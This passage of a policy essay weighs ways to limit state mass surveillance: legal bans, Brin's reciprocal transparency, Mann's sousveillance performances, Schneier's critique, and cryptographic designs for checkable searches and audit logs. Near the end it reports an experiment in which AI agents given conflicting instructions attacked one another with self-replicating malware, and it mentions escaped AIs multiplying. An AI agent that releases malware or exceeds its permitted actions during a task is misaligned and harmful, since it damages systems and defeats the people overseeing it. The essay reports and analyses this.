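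Other proposals would limit what agencies collect and keep. EPIC would restrict Section 702 surveillance to foreign powers and their agents and shorten the time agencies may store data. Toomey and Gorski, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, would bar bulk surveillance without suspicion. Friedman and Citron, in *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, argue that police at every level should stop collecting data in bulk at least until the practice meets basic requirements of the rule of law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants a law that would require federal law enforcement to have probable cause of a crime before using any surveillance that impinges on constitutional rights, and would let people sue if agencies target them unlawfully.

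These limits on collection address the fear of lasting tyranny better than a warrant rule does, because a government cannot search records that were never collected or have already been deleted. A warrant rule leaves the database in place, and a government that ignored or replaced judges could search it immediately.

Amodei and Patel would also restrict AI surveillance by law. Amodei's example is a government that records every conversation on street corners. He thinks this would probably not violate the US Constitution, since the conversations are public. In the past nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe and combine them to estimate the loyalties of most citizens. He supports new legislation and "maybe even a constitutional amendment". An amendment would be much harder to pass, but a later Congress could not repeal it by an ordinary vote.

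Abroad, he would go further. He suggests that some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should count as a crime against humanity, and he proposes a coalition of democracies whose members must reject AI-powered repression. At home, he suggests that anyone facing a lawsuit or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

Patel also wants laws against an AI surveillance state, but he distrusts broader regulation of AI. He fears that officials could use a vague phrase such as "threats to national security" to punish a company whose model refuses to help with surveillance. Amodei would let the government block dangerous models, but only for four specified risks and with protections against political favouritism. They disagree about whether a government can have that power without using it against models that refuse to help with its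 surveillance.

### Real threats

A ban could prevent governments from detecting some of their enemies. Amodei accepts that the state has a "legitimate, often existential" interest in protecting its population, and his company supplies AI to US defence and intelligence agencies. His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That rule clearly excludes a democracy watching all of its own citizens. It is less clear how it applies to a programme such as Section 702, which targets foreigners but also collects Americans' messages.

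Most of the proposals would still let the police watch a suspect. That is enough for ordinary crime and most terrorism, where investigators often have a reason to look at a particular person. It would fail against the easily made weapon Bostrom imagines, because a person nobody suspected could use the weapon before anyone applied for a warrant. Caplan concedes that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. But he thinks history shows that people underrate moderation and inaction, since few problems proved as intolerable as they first seemed.

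### Regimes that fell

East Germany is a counterexample to the idea that surveillance makes a government permanent. Its secret police, the Stasi, kept files on millions of people, but the state still collapsed. Patel replies that the guards at the Berlin Wall were human, and that obedient machines would have fired.

On Caplan's account, the decisive change took place in Moscow, where the Communist Party had chosen a reformer as its leader. This suggests that obedient machines would not have saved a regime whose leaders no longer wanted to order a crackdown, but that a committed leader with such machines would have been much harder to remove than any East German ruler. The evidence cannot settle the matter, because the communist governments of eastern Europe fell together and, as Caplan says, basically count as one case.

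New technology can also help the opposition. Fax machines and photocopiers helped people in the Soviet bloc learn about the outside world and organise. Patel would like AI to do the same for citizens today, but he doubts it will. He expects AI to multiply whatever power people already have, which would favour governments because they start with a monopoly on violence.

### Getting around a ban

A government that wants the data may find another way to get it. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told Congress that reforming any single statute was unlikely to make much difference, because agencies could rely on more permissive powers or buy the information. Even letting a law expire may change little at first. Congress failed to renew Section 702 by its June 2026 deadline, but the approvals already in force remained valid until about March 2027, according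 to FAI's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance*. During a lapse, the government could not add new targets or issue new orders to companies.

Officials can also redefine the words of a law that limits surveillance. Under the Patriot Act the NSA could collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and it decided that every telephone record in the country was relevant because some might be useful later. Patel expects any government to give its own mass surveillance a different name. He also doesn't think refusals by AI companies would stop it for long, since freely available models will soon be good enough to take notes on a camera feed.

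Goitein's testimony supports broader reform, and a ban that covered personal data from any source would be harder to evade than one aimed at a single programme. Someone would still have to notice when an agency broke it. The public learned the details of the telephone programme from Snowden's leak, and if AI replaces the analysts, fewer people will be able to leak such information.

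## The case that citizens should watch those who watch them

A ban on mass surveillance works only if somebody can catch an agency breaking it. For this reason, David Brin would put more effort into letting people see what governments and companies do than into stopping those institutions from watching them.

### Brin's argument

Brin begins by predicting that surveillance tools will spread regardless of the law. When he wrote *The Transparent Society* in the late 1990s, engineers could already build a video camera smaller than a sugar cube, and the price of cameras disguised as household objects had dropped from $2,500 to $399. He expected miniature drones to follow. "The rich, the powerful, and figures of authority will have them," he wrote, whether legally or in secret.

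Brin also expected voters to accept it. The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing Brin's argument for Econlib in 2013, recalls a passage in which Brin imagined terrorists toppling both towers of New York's World Trade Center and the FBI then asking for new powers. Brin published the passage three years before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In *On Surveillance and Privacy* (2010), Brin says he spent a decade challenging privacy advocates to name a time when restricting the flow of information had kept elites blind for long, and that nobody came up with a major example. This is a demanding test, because limits can reduce what a government sees without blinding it. Congress, for example, ended the bulk collection of telephone records, and Washington State has limited how long agencies may keep licence-plate pictures. Brin could reply that agencies now buy much of what they are not allowed to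 collect. The record does show that elites look for ways around limits, but it does not show that limits are useless.

Third, Brin argues in *Omniveillance and Ubiquitous Law Enforcement* (2015) that a law against snooping works only if the elites are "already accountable enough to obey laws", since otherwise they will pretend to comply. The US Postal Service, for example, photographs the outside of all mail, and he asks how anyone plans to stop it. He thinks accountability comes only from transparency, so citizens have to make the powerful visible before privacy laws can work.

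The same reasoning applies to Brin's remedy. His open city needs a rule that keeps cameras running in the police station, and a police chief who answers to nobody could ignore that rule as easily as a privacy law. A reader of Futurismic's *David Brin talks sousveillance* asked who would enforce reciprocal accountability. Brin's answer is that countries such as the United States already have courts, a press and rival institutions that do some of this enforcement and can do more. That is reasonable for a country that is already partly free, but it offers much less to people whose government jails them for filming the police.

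Kling sets out the possible arrangements in a grid adapted from Brin's book:

| | Government has surveillance technology | Government lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizens have it** | Transparent society | Unstable government |
| **Citizens lack it** | Oppression | "Privacy utopia" |

Many libertarians would like to restrict the government and leave everyone else alone. Brin thinks this is dangerous, because a weak government can fall to a dictator in an emergency, as he believes happened in Russia after 1917 and Germany in 1933. He also argues that surveillance alone doesn't create a tyranny, since tyrants have also relied on indoctrination, terror, informers and tricking people into working for the secret police. If citizens can resist those methods, he says, their government can see a great deal without enslaving them. This argument was more reassuring when he made it in 1998 than it is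 now, because AI that reads everyone's messages could do much of the informers' work.

Brin also wants leaders under scrutiny because they make mistakes and hate to hear about them. He applies this to the fear that a small group could kill everyone, the central problem in Bostrom's paper. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of his talk *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, Brin says that Chinese intellectuals cite this danger to justify central control. He replies that centrally controlled societies are stable but always "stupid", and that about 90 per cent of error detection happens between equals. He may be right about bad policy, but Bostrom's hypothetical attackers use ordinary materials and need to succeed only once, and a crowd of amateur watchers would have as much trouble spotting them as the police would.

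### How openness might protect privacy

Brin does not want to abolish privacy. He compares his ideal to a restaurant, where diners could easily listen to the next table but seldom do, because other people would notice and think badly of them. Paper screens between the tables would make the room feel more private, but an eavesdropper could listen through them unnoticed. Brin concludes that people protect their privacy best when they can catch whoever is invading it.

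The comparison depends on the snoop being in the room. Someone looking through a lamp-post camera may be miles away, and the person on the pavement doesn't know anyone is watching. In his first chapter, Brin raises the possibility that people will run their own search programs "to alert the watched about the watchers", but he leaves the question open. Without some such tool, a network of open cameras would be more like the paper screens than the open dining room.

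### Mann's wearable cameras

The inventor Steve Mann built wearable computers and cameras, and used them to treat organisations the way the organisations treated their customers. He called this "reflectionism" because it was meant to show the watchers their own behaviour, as a mirror would, and make them question it. He had little faith in regulation, which he thought pacified people while leaving others in control of the data.

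In 2001 Mann and his students staged five kinds of performance in the shopping district of a large Canadian city, and Mann and colleagues described them in 2003. On the street, a performer carried a battery-powered projector that showed live pictures of passers-by on the pavement, along with a company's web address. People asked what he was selling and rarely objected to appearing in what looked like an advertisement. When the performers hid the camera, people hunted for it and seemed amused.

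Shop staff were less welcoming. In one performance the wearer's camera flashed and clicked every 19 seconds, and the projector showed the pictures beside slogans such as "CAMERAS REDUCE CRIME". Security guards and managers often told the performers to stop. Objections were strongest in places with many cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewellery shops.

The staff usually relented if the wearer seemed to have no choice. One trick was to loudly tell an imaginary boss over a headset that people were objecting to being photographed. Another was to explain that the device was screwed on and would not come off. Refusing to stop made the confrontation worse, claiming that an employer required the pictures kept it neutral, and being physically unable to stop generally made the filming acceptable.

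In another performance, the team used hidden cameras to record shop workers explaining the dark domes on their ceilings. One said they were temperature sensors, and a record-shop owner said they were light fixtures. The performers later returned wearing screens that played the answers. The team had trouble finding anyone responsible for the shops' own cameras. Managers blamed head office, and head offices blamed their insurers. Some managers pretended to be sales clerks and said only the manager could give permission to film.

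The performances are good evidence that people who run cameras dislike being filmed, but weak evidence that filming makes anyone accountable, because the people filmed were mostly clerks and guards with no say over the surveillance. Mann and colleagues do not count how often staff objected, and the performers were not neutral observers. Staff also accepted the cameras most readily when the wearers seemed powerless, which is awkward for the theory that filming empowers people. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that universal watching might "only serve the ends of the existing dominant power structure".

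Mann's ideal is a balance between surveillance and sousveillance. "Surveillance is only a half-truth," he said in remarks reported by the privacy association IAPP. "Without sousveillance, it's out of balance." He and a colleague, Joseph Ferenbok, classified societies by how much of each they allow. DATA-PSST's *In a Veillance Society, can we resist dataveillance of our selves?* (2014) explains that "equiveillance" is the balanced state, while "McVeillance" is surveillance combined with a ban on watching back, as in a casino that films its customers and forbids them to film it.

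It is unclear what would have to be equal for the two to balance. A shop may have years of footage of thousands of customers, while a customer with a camera has a few minutes of footage of one guard. John Danaher points out in an essay for IEET, a technology think tank, that Mann's definition of watching covers more than video. But a customer cannot use a wearable camera to see what is in the shop's database.

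### Schneier's objection and Brin's reply

Bruce Schneier, in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), thinks that even equal information would leave the weaker party exposed. In his example, a police officer stops someone and demands identification. With the name, the officer can search police databases, create a record or put the person on a terrorist watch list. Learning the officer's name gives the citizen no comparable power. Likewise, a patient told to undress gains nothing if the doctor undresses too.

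He suggests thinking of a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. He gives no numbers, but if the citizen's exponent is 2 and the officer's is 3, ten units of information are worth 100 to the citizen and 1,000 to the officer. If both get twenty units instead, the values rise to 400 and 8,000, so the gap grows from 900 to 7,600 even though both learned the same amount.

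Schneier concludes that forcing the government to be open is generally good because it reduces the difference in power between the government and ordinary people, while forcing ordinary people to be open is generally bad because it increases that difference. He wants cameras on police officers and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, but opposes monitoring everyone without a warrant.

His example of openness working is Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested in 2005 over a shooting. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath questioning Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

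Brin responds to Schneier in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*. He first argues that mutual openness would not be a new kind of society, since markets, science and democracy have depended on it for two centuries. He then replaces "information" with "secrets" in Schneier's equation, arguing that the powerful also get more out of a secret than the weak do, so a society full of secrets may suit them even better.

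He also argues that citizens can raise their own exponent. They can set elites against one another, as when regulators take on tycoons or trial lawyers sue corporations, and they can pool their influence in campaigning organisations. He says judges throw out the charges "every time" an angry officer arrests someone for recording the police, though he gives no count. He notes that Schneier eventually praises citizens who record officials, which is what Brin wanted all along. He also asks who would decide which people are a dangerous elite if only the powerful were to be watched, and he expects the elites to write the definition and exploit the exceptions.

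Schneier's main premise still holds. Brin accepts that one citizen facing one officer is at a disadvantage when he advises people to pool their influence, and joining a campaign group does little for a driver at the roadside. Crespo's recording helped him because a court was willing to hear it. Brin's point about secrets also holds, and Schneier hardly disputes it, since he too wants open government.

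Brin and Schneier still disagree about whether a society can expose the powerful without exposing everyone else. Brin's question about who defines the elite is easier to answer for public officials than he suggests, because freedom of information and open-meeting laws already identify them by office. His own book cites such laws as achievements. The line is harder to draw for companies and rich private citizens. Schneier's arrangement is plainly better for ordinary people if a government can be kept from collecting everything, and Brin's is the better fallback if it can't.

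### Where an open society would settle

In a 2011 interview with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Brin predicted that people in a transparent society would learn discretion. They would closely watch anyone who might be cheating or scheming and otherwise leave one another alone, partly out of self-interest, because each of them would someday need allies against a busybody.

Goertzel thought this was one of several "attractors", or states towards which such a society might drift. He thought endless spying might also become the culture and leave no privacy, or companies might make their employees watch one another constantly. Brin agreed that the older, top-down arrangements have a strong pull, and said it was smart to ask whether the cure might be worse than the disease.

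Goertzel had considered the possibilities two years earlier in *Happy Goldfish Bowl to You, to Me, to Everyone*. He used "sousveillance" more broadly than Mann, to mean that everybody can see everybody. In the weak form, people can see what others do. In the strong form, advanced technology would also let them see into one another's minds. Goertzel thought exposing everyone's oddities might increase the pressure to conform, or might make people more tolerant. He thought strong sousveillance could allow new kinds of shared thinking and perhaps a unified "overmind". He left open whether either form would turn out well.

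People who differ from their neighbours or are hiding from someone have the most to lose from mutual visibility. Brin acknowledges the danger to the first group. In blog posts from 2023 and 2024, collected with *Contemplating life*, he cites China's social credit system as an example of a conformist majority using mutual visibility to bully dissidents and eccentrics. His remedy is a culture in which nosiness is the least popular vice, so that people turn on the bully instead of the eccentric. Such a culture would help, but the minorities who need it most are often those the majority already dislikes, and they would be at risk if cameras spread before tolerance did.

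It would also do little for a woman whose violent former partner is looking for her. He has to find her only once, and a reputation for nosiness will not deter him. The best reply is to restrict and log searches, as Washington State does with its licence-plate readers, so that an abuser risks being caught. Brin wonders whether the open city should bar convicted criminals from its cameras, but that would exclude only abusers who had already been convicted, and it would let officials decide who may look.

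Wearable cameras with AI are now testing the norm Brin relies on. Peter Diamandis, founder of the Xprize Foundation, argued in June 2026 that the coming billions of connected sensors will be good for society because people behave better when watched. Novak (2026), in *Xprize Founder Insists All the New Tech That's Surveilling Humans Makes Us 'Behave Better'*, asks who would actually be monitored. Doctorow (2026), in *Scrutinized*, admits that glasses able to remind him of people's names are "very seductive" because he is mildly face-blind, but he still calls them "pervert glasses". Ling (2026), in *The Participatory Panopticon*, tells readers to "stop filming each other". Brin is counting on this sort of disapproval, though it has not kept the glasses off the market.

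### Who has the time and tools to look

Access to every camera would not give citizens the time to watch. Residents of Brin's open city can look into the police control room, but few would spend an evening watching it. One reply is that a few watchers may be enough. If officers cannot tell when anyone is looking, they have the same reason as Bentham's prisoners to behave.

Misconduct is much harder to recognise in a database than on a screen. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, describes how US agencies could match posts about a protest with data they have bought. Someone who once linked a TikTok account to a shop for a discount may have revealed whose account it is. Part of Ball's account is a scenario, but it shows why protesters who had the same files would not learn as much from them without the software and staff to search them.

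Since 2023, Brin has argued that humans cannot keep up with AI systems, so people should reward distinct AIs for reporting one another's faults, as societies set lawyers against lawyers. In a conversation recorded for Mindplex during the 2024 US election campaign, he proposed that every AI above a certain level should register an identity stored in a known physical place. Anyone dealing with an AI could check its identity and reputation, and refuse to do business with it if it had none. He hoped that access to electricity and chips would give the AIs a reason to cooperate.

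Goertzel, who took part, liked the idea of verified identities but wanted to secure them with cryptography, because soldiers or spies could seize a physical object. He also pointed out that 10,000 AIs, unlike 10,000 humans, could merge into one mind, so the system would work only if most of them wanted to stay separate. Goertzel thought mutual accountability would be vital just after AI reached human level, but he was not sure that a superintelligence would need it, because an engineered mind might avoid self-deception in some other way. Brin replied that reciprocal accountability is the only thing that has ever worked among humans, so it should be the default.

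Brin expanded the proposal in his March 2026 book, *AIlien Minds*. That month he told Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026) that every AI agent should carry a unique licence, and that people would need "white hat" AI to fight the bad actors for them. In a May update to the book, he argued against relying on confining AIs, because those that escaped would be the ones that multiplied.

An experiment by Anthropic has since shown how badly competition can go without rules. The company gave three of its Claude agents the same software project with incompatible instructions and did not tell them about one another. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and attacked with self-replicating malware. In *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (2026), Brin takes this as proof that AIs need clear incentives and accountability, and he also warns that agents with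 a common target can collaborate. The experiment shows that AIs will fight one another, but it does not show that they will report misconduct honestly to the public, which his remedy requires.

Better tools would still help citizens use the information they can get. A campaign group could use AI to search thousands of police reports that nobody has had time to read. But AI would not give the group access to records that the Border Patrol refuses to release, and a government with the same AI would have far more data to analyze.

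### State secrets

Some of that refusal is legitimate. If the police published their plans for a raid, the suspects would leave, and naming an undercover officer could get the officer killed. In a world like Bostrom's, officials might also know how to make a weapon that nobody else should learn to make.

Kling thinks Brin would regard Edward Snowden, who exposed the US telephone programme, as a hero. Brin compares whistle-blowers to T-cells, which search the blood for harmful substances, and thinks secrecy mostly leads to abuse and incompetence. Kling adds that outsiders might suggest better uses for what the government knows. He mentions a Russian warning that might have prevented the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. But publishing that warning would also have tipped off the suspects.

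The better defence of openness is that citizens can often judge a programme without seeing its operational details. The US government could have published its secret interpretation of the Patriot Act without naming a single suspect. It could also disclose many operations after they end. But officials would still decide what had to stay secret in the meantime, and a system that relies on whistle-blowers to correct them needs people willing to risk prison. Citizens would need some way to know, without seeing the files that remain secret, that officials had followed the rules.

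## The case for surveillance that outsiders can check

Since the 1980s, cryptographers have been developing ways to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. People who accept that some surveillance must stay secret want officials to use these methods to prove they followed the rules, so that the public need not take their word for it.

Both sides would have to give something up. The police could search the records of people they do not suspect, which many supporters of a ban would forbid. But the police would see only the result of the search, and would no longer hold everyone's records in a form they could read.

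### Releasing only the answer

A bomb-sniffing dog can signal that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog as an example of "structured transparency". A system has this property to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. A secret ballot is another example, because everyone learns the total but not how their neighbours voted.

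Once an agency has a copy of some data, usually little except the law prevents it from using the copy for something else. Useful facts also come bundled with irrelevant ones, so a detective who wants to know whether a suspect entered a shop has to watch video of the other customers. A government can appoint an inspector to prevent misuse, but then the inspector sees everything too, and somebody has to watch the inspector. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. They think cryptography can ease it, since an auditor could test encrypted records for signs of fraud and learn only the result.

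They list five requirements, which would look like this if police wanted to search phone records:

| Requirement | In a search of phone records |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Computers compare the records without anyone reading them |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the answer to other people's records |
| Input verification | The police can confirm that the records really came from the phone company |
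| Output verification | An auditor can confirm that the computers ran the approved search |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the search without the consent of those responsible for it |

### One phone out of 150,000

Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a search of this kind around a real FBI investigation. To find bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits, the FBI obtained "tower dumps", lists of the phones near a mobile phone mast at a given time. The lists covered three robberies and about 150,000 users. Only one phone appeared on the lists for all three, and the FBI arrested its owner and proved he was one of the robbers.

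The FBI had also collected the numbers of roughly 150,000 bystanders. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) point out in a follow-up paper, *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, that outsiders do not know whether the bureau kept those numbers, investigated any of the people or shared the lists with other agencies.

The police needed only the overlap between the lists. The researchers use encryption that several agencies can add and remove in any order, so the overlap can be found without reading the rest. One of their two methods, the Pohlig-Hellman cipher, raises a number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. Suppose the prime is 23, the phone number is 2, and two agencies have the secret powers 3 and 5. If the first agency goes first, it turns 2 into 8, and the second turns 8 into 16 (8⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 16).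 If the second agency goes first, 2 becomes 9 and then 16 again. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody can feasibly unscramble without the secret powers.

With the same keys, this cipher always turns the same phone number into the same result. That makes it good for finding matches but bad for storage, because anyone who stole the lists could follow a phone from one to the next. For storage, the researchers use another method, ElGamal, which mixes in a new random number each time, so that the same phone looks different in every entry. The search converts the entries from one form of encryption to the other:

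1. A repository stores every phone number under the ElGamal keys of all the agencies taking part, say three.
2. Each agency creates a temporary Pohlig-Hellman key for this search.
3. The first agency removes its own ElGamal layer from each entry and adds a Pohlig-Hellman layer. It cannot read the numbers, because the other agencies' layers are still in place.
4. The second and third agencies do the same in turn. If the temporary secret powers are u, v and w, a phone number m has now become m^(uvw), whoever went first.
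5. The agencies compare the three lists. A phone that was near all three banks has the same scrambled value on each.
6. If there are about as many matches as they expected, the agencies remove their layers from the matching entries and read those numbers. If there are far too many, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and then nobody can read any of them.

The first version took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 entries. By 2016 the researchers had cut this to 10.5 minutes by using better computers that handled many entries at once. Even two hours would hardly matter in an investigation that lasts for days.

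The 2016 paper also covers contact chaining, in which investigators look for a suspect's associates by following phone calls from one person to the next. If each person has contacted 30 others, three steps reach 27,000 people, nearly all of them irrelevant. A suspect who orders from a popular pizzeria is two steps from all its other recent customers. Under the proposal, the 27,000 numbers would remain encrypted, and the agencies would decrypt only those that also appeared on another list, such as a tower dump.

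The method needs several known places and times to compare, so it suits serial robbers much better than Bostrom's lone attacker, who might strike only once. It also assumes that at least one agency would refuse to collude, because together the agencies hold all the keys and could decrypt the whole repository.

Segal and colleagues also propose an "openness principle". Under this principle, investigators may keep the details of a case secret, but any procedure that involves the private data of people who are not under suspicion must be public and unclassified. The US telephone programme would have violated it because the programme depended on a secret interpretation of the law. But the public cannot learn from the encryption how often agencies run such searches, or whether a judge approved them.

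### A public log of secret orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) tries to fill this gap for the court orders that US agencies use to obtain people's data from technology companies. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the customer. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but many become permanent because courts forget about them. Much of what the public knows comes from the companies' voluntary reports. Google, for instance, reported 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, affecting 57,392 accounts.

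Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had suggested attaching a public cover sheet to each sealed order, with basic facts such as the type of data and the suspected crime. Frankle and colleagues replace the paper sheet with a public online log that nobody can edit or erase.

A judge who issues an order posts a "commitment" to it, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which hides the order but prevents the judge from later substituting a different one. One standard method combines the document m with a random number r to give c = gᵐhʳ, again as a remainder after dividing by a large prime, where g and h are fixed public numbers. Any document could have produced c with some choice of r, so c reveals nothing about the order, but finding a second document and random number that produce c is practically impossible. The judge also posts the date on which the seal expires. After that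 date, anyone can ask the court to reveal the order and can check that it matches the commitment.

The agency then posts a commitment to the request it sends to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the judge's order. Such a proof lets readers verify that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company likewise proves that it handed over only the data the order covered. If linking a request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that the request matches one of the orders issued in the past month.

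Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 for forging judges' signatures and eavesdropping on a love interest for about a year. Under their system, the prosecutor would also have had to prove that the request matched an order in the log, so a forged signature would not have been enough.

The courts would also publish totals, without any judge revealing an individual figure. Suppose one judge has issued seven orders and another four, and three appeal courts compute the total. The first judge splits 7 into 52, −61 and 16 and sends one part to each court. The second splits 4 into −20, 33 and −9 and does the same. Each court adds the two parts it receives, and the courts announce 32, −28 and 7, which sum to 11. With only two judges, each could find the other's figure by subtracting their own from the total, but this would not work with hundreds of judges.

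The actual design uses the 12 federal appeal courts, and the figures stay secret as long as at least one court's server is secure. In tests on invented data, the appeal courts' share of the work took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. Answering questions such as how many judges had ordered data from Google more than ten times took far longer, up to tens of minutes. That is acceptable for a report that appears once or twice a year.

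Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can guarantee that a log matches what happened. If an agency sends a company a different request from the one it logged, the company can tell the judge, and the agency can report a company that misbehaves. But the two could collude and log nothing. In that case, Frankle and colleagues would rely on the judge at a later trial to ask whether the police had logged the search that produced the evidence. This would not help people who never go on trial. It also might not help after one of the Border Patrol's "wall" stops, because the judge might not know there had been a search.

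### What institutions have to add

Requiring three keys to unlock surveillance records offers little more protection than requiring one if the same minister can dismiss all three keyholders. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* therefore describes a version that involves all three branches of government. An intelligence agency would request a warrant, a judge would sign it, and a legislative oversight body would certify that it had counted the warrant in the statistics for Congress. The records would unlock only after all three steps, possibly within seconds of the judge's signature. Each of the three bodies could stop an improper search.

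To be independent of the agency they audit, the auditors need funding that the agency cannot cut and that is large enough to hire people who understand the software. Without engineers, an oversight body would have to ask the agency whether the system was working. The legislature could set the auditors' budget for several years at a time, which would make it harder to punish them for an embarrassing report.

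People also need to find out eventually that an agency has searched their data, or they cannot challenge the search. The usual compromise is delayed notice, under which the agency tells the person once the investigation no longer depends on secrecy. In the bank robbery example, the agencies would notify the owner of any phone whose number they decrypted. The other 149,999 people would not need letters, but they could learn from published statistics how many such searches had taken place.

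At present, a forgotten seal on a surveillance order stays in place, which suits anyone who wants the order hidden. Seals should instead expire automatically unless a judge renews them. The agency would then have to explain why it still needed the secrecy. The records and the law that allows the searches should have expiry dates too. Legislators would then have to look at the results of the searches before renewing the law.

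Exceptions can undo these dates. Flock Safety, the company behind the licence-plate cameras in Washington State, announced in August 2026 that it would cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, but would keep data longer if it was evidence tied to a case number. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, warned that police might store data indefinitely if the exception covered everything a search touched, not just the evidence it found.

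### Software that audits the searches

Police make too many searches for supervisors to check each one. Flock, which has more than 120,000 cameras across the United States, logs every search. In April 2026 it launched Audit Assistance, a tool that flags unusual searches. Kantra (2026) gives the example of an officer who looks up the same plate under several case numbers. About a third of Flock's customers had turned the tool on by August, according to WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*.

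That month the company required all police customers to use it by 1 January 2027. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that the system will lock out anyone whose searches look abnormal until the agency has reviewed them. Officers will also have to enter a code from their department's records system that ties each search to a case.

The tool has already exposed some misconduct. Savannah's police department fired six employees, including four officers, after accusing them of searching for friends and family and of letting an outside officer use its cameras. The sheriff of Bibb County, also in Georgia, credited the tool with uncovering three deputies who allegedly tracked people they had relationships with. A month-long audit in Atlanta covered 115,578 searches and flagged about 79, or 0.07 per cent, for further review, according to Abusaid (2026),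 in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*.

More than 0.07 per cent of searches may be improper. The ACLU points out that nobody independent has evaluated the tool, which might be catching 95 per cent of offenders or 5 per cent. An outside tester could find out by planting fake improper searches in the log and counting how many the software flags.

Software that looks for unusual behaviour probably works best against careless offenders, such as the former Milwaukee officer who looked up his partner's location 124 times. An officer who searches once, using a genuine case number, looks like any other officer doing ordinary work, and one search may be enough to find someone. Police have also evaded Flock's controls. When the company began blocking searches for forbidden purposes, officers found that the system accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe"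 as a reason.

The tool would be even less effective against misuse that a whole department had adopted as policy, because the searches would no longer be unusual. Outsiders with access to the logs are better placed to catch this kind of misuse. EFF analysed millions of Flock searches and found that agencies' searches had gone well beyond specific criminal investigations, which it blamed on the lack of a warrant requirement. According to a list of abuses kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that has sued over the cameras, reporters in Florida noticed odd patterns in a department's audit data, and the authorities then arrested a deputy for allegedly searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

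One of the firm's lawyers, Robert Frommer, called Flock's changes "window dressing" because police officers would still decide whom to search for, and he thinks judges should. He has a point, since an audit comes after the search, and by then a stalker may already have the address. But requiring a warrant would not expose an officer who lied to the judge, so warrants and audits work better together.

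### What a proof cannot show

The police could replace the three banks with three opposition rallies. The agencies would follow the same six steps, the encryption would protect everyone who attended only one or two, and the system would produce a list of the government's most committed critics. Every proof in the public log could still be valid. Trask and colleagues accept that their tools are "morally agnostic", and that people should ask for whom an "ideal" flow of information is ideal.

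Judges and legislators therefore have to decide which questions an agency may ask, and the public must be able to read their rules. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* explores whether cryptography could provide some accountability even when the law itself is secret. Requiring officials to prove that they are obeying a secret rule is better than nothing, because it would expose those who break it. But even if the NSA had proved that it was following its secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, Americans still would not have known that the interpretation covered all their phone records.

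Many rules also depend on judgement. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI may search Section 702 data only if specific facts make the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. A computer can confirm that an agent typed something in the box for facts, but a person has to decide whether those facts are good enough. The bureau was still violating Section 702's limits in 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026).

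Part of the difficulty is that some claims about secret data depend on an outside judgement, such as a doctor's opinion of a patient's records. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no method can verify every claim of this kind while keeping the data secret, even if the verifier has plenty of time.

Their argument uses a huge table of random zeros and ones. Each row stands for a possible secret, which is valid if the row contains only zeros. A cheat can pick any row and pretend it is all zeros. To catch the cheat, the verifier has to look up that row in the real table, and the lookup reveals which row it is.

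The problem goes away if whoever makes the judgement signs each answer, because the prover can show that a valid signature exists without revealing what was signed. Chiesa and colleagues do not discuss surveillance, but Frankle and colleagues' log works in much the same way, with judges vouching for their own orders. The log can show that a judge approved a search, but not that the judge read the application carefully or was right to approve it.

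Checkable systems might also lead to more surveillance. A legislator who would never let the police read 150,000 people's phone records might readily approve a search that exposes one person, and then approve thousands more. Someone would have to maintain the encrypted repository, and a future government that controlled all the keyholders could order them to unlock it.

An agency could also bypass the system, for example by buying location data from a broker, which requires no keys, judge or log entry. The proofs about its official searches would all still be correct. Checkable surveillance would therefore require a ban on unchecked surveillance, including data purchases, and inspectors who can enter an agency's offices and examine its computers and bills.

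## How much AI has cut the cost of watching everyone

An agency that has collected or bought everyone's data still has to make sense of it. Until recently, that took people to read the letters, listen to the calls and watch the film. There were never enough of them to examine a whole population closely, and this shortage is the labour constraint.

Having people watch each of 100 million security cameras around the clock would take roughly 440 million full-time employees, more than the population of the United States, since a year has 8,760 hours and each employee works about 2,000 of them. If each employee watched ten screens at once, 44 million would be enough, but they would miss a lot. Agencies therefore chose their targets before watching them, and most footage of everyone else went unseen.

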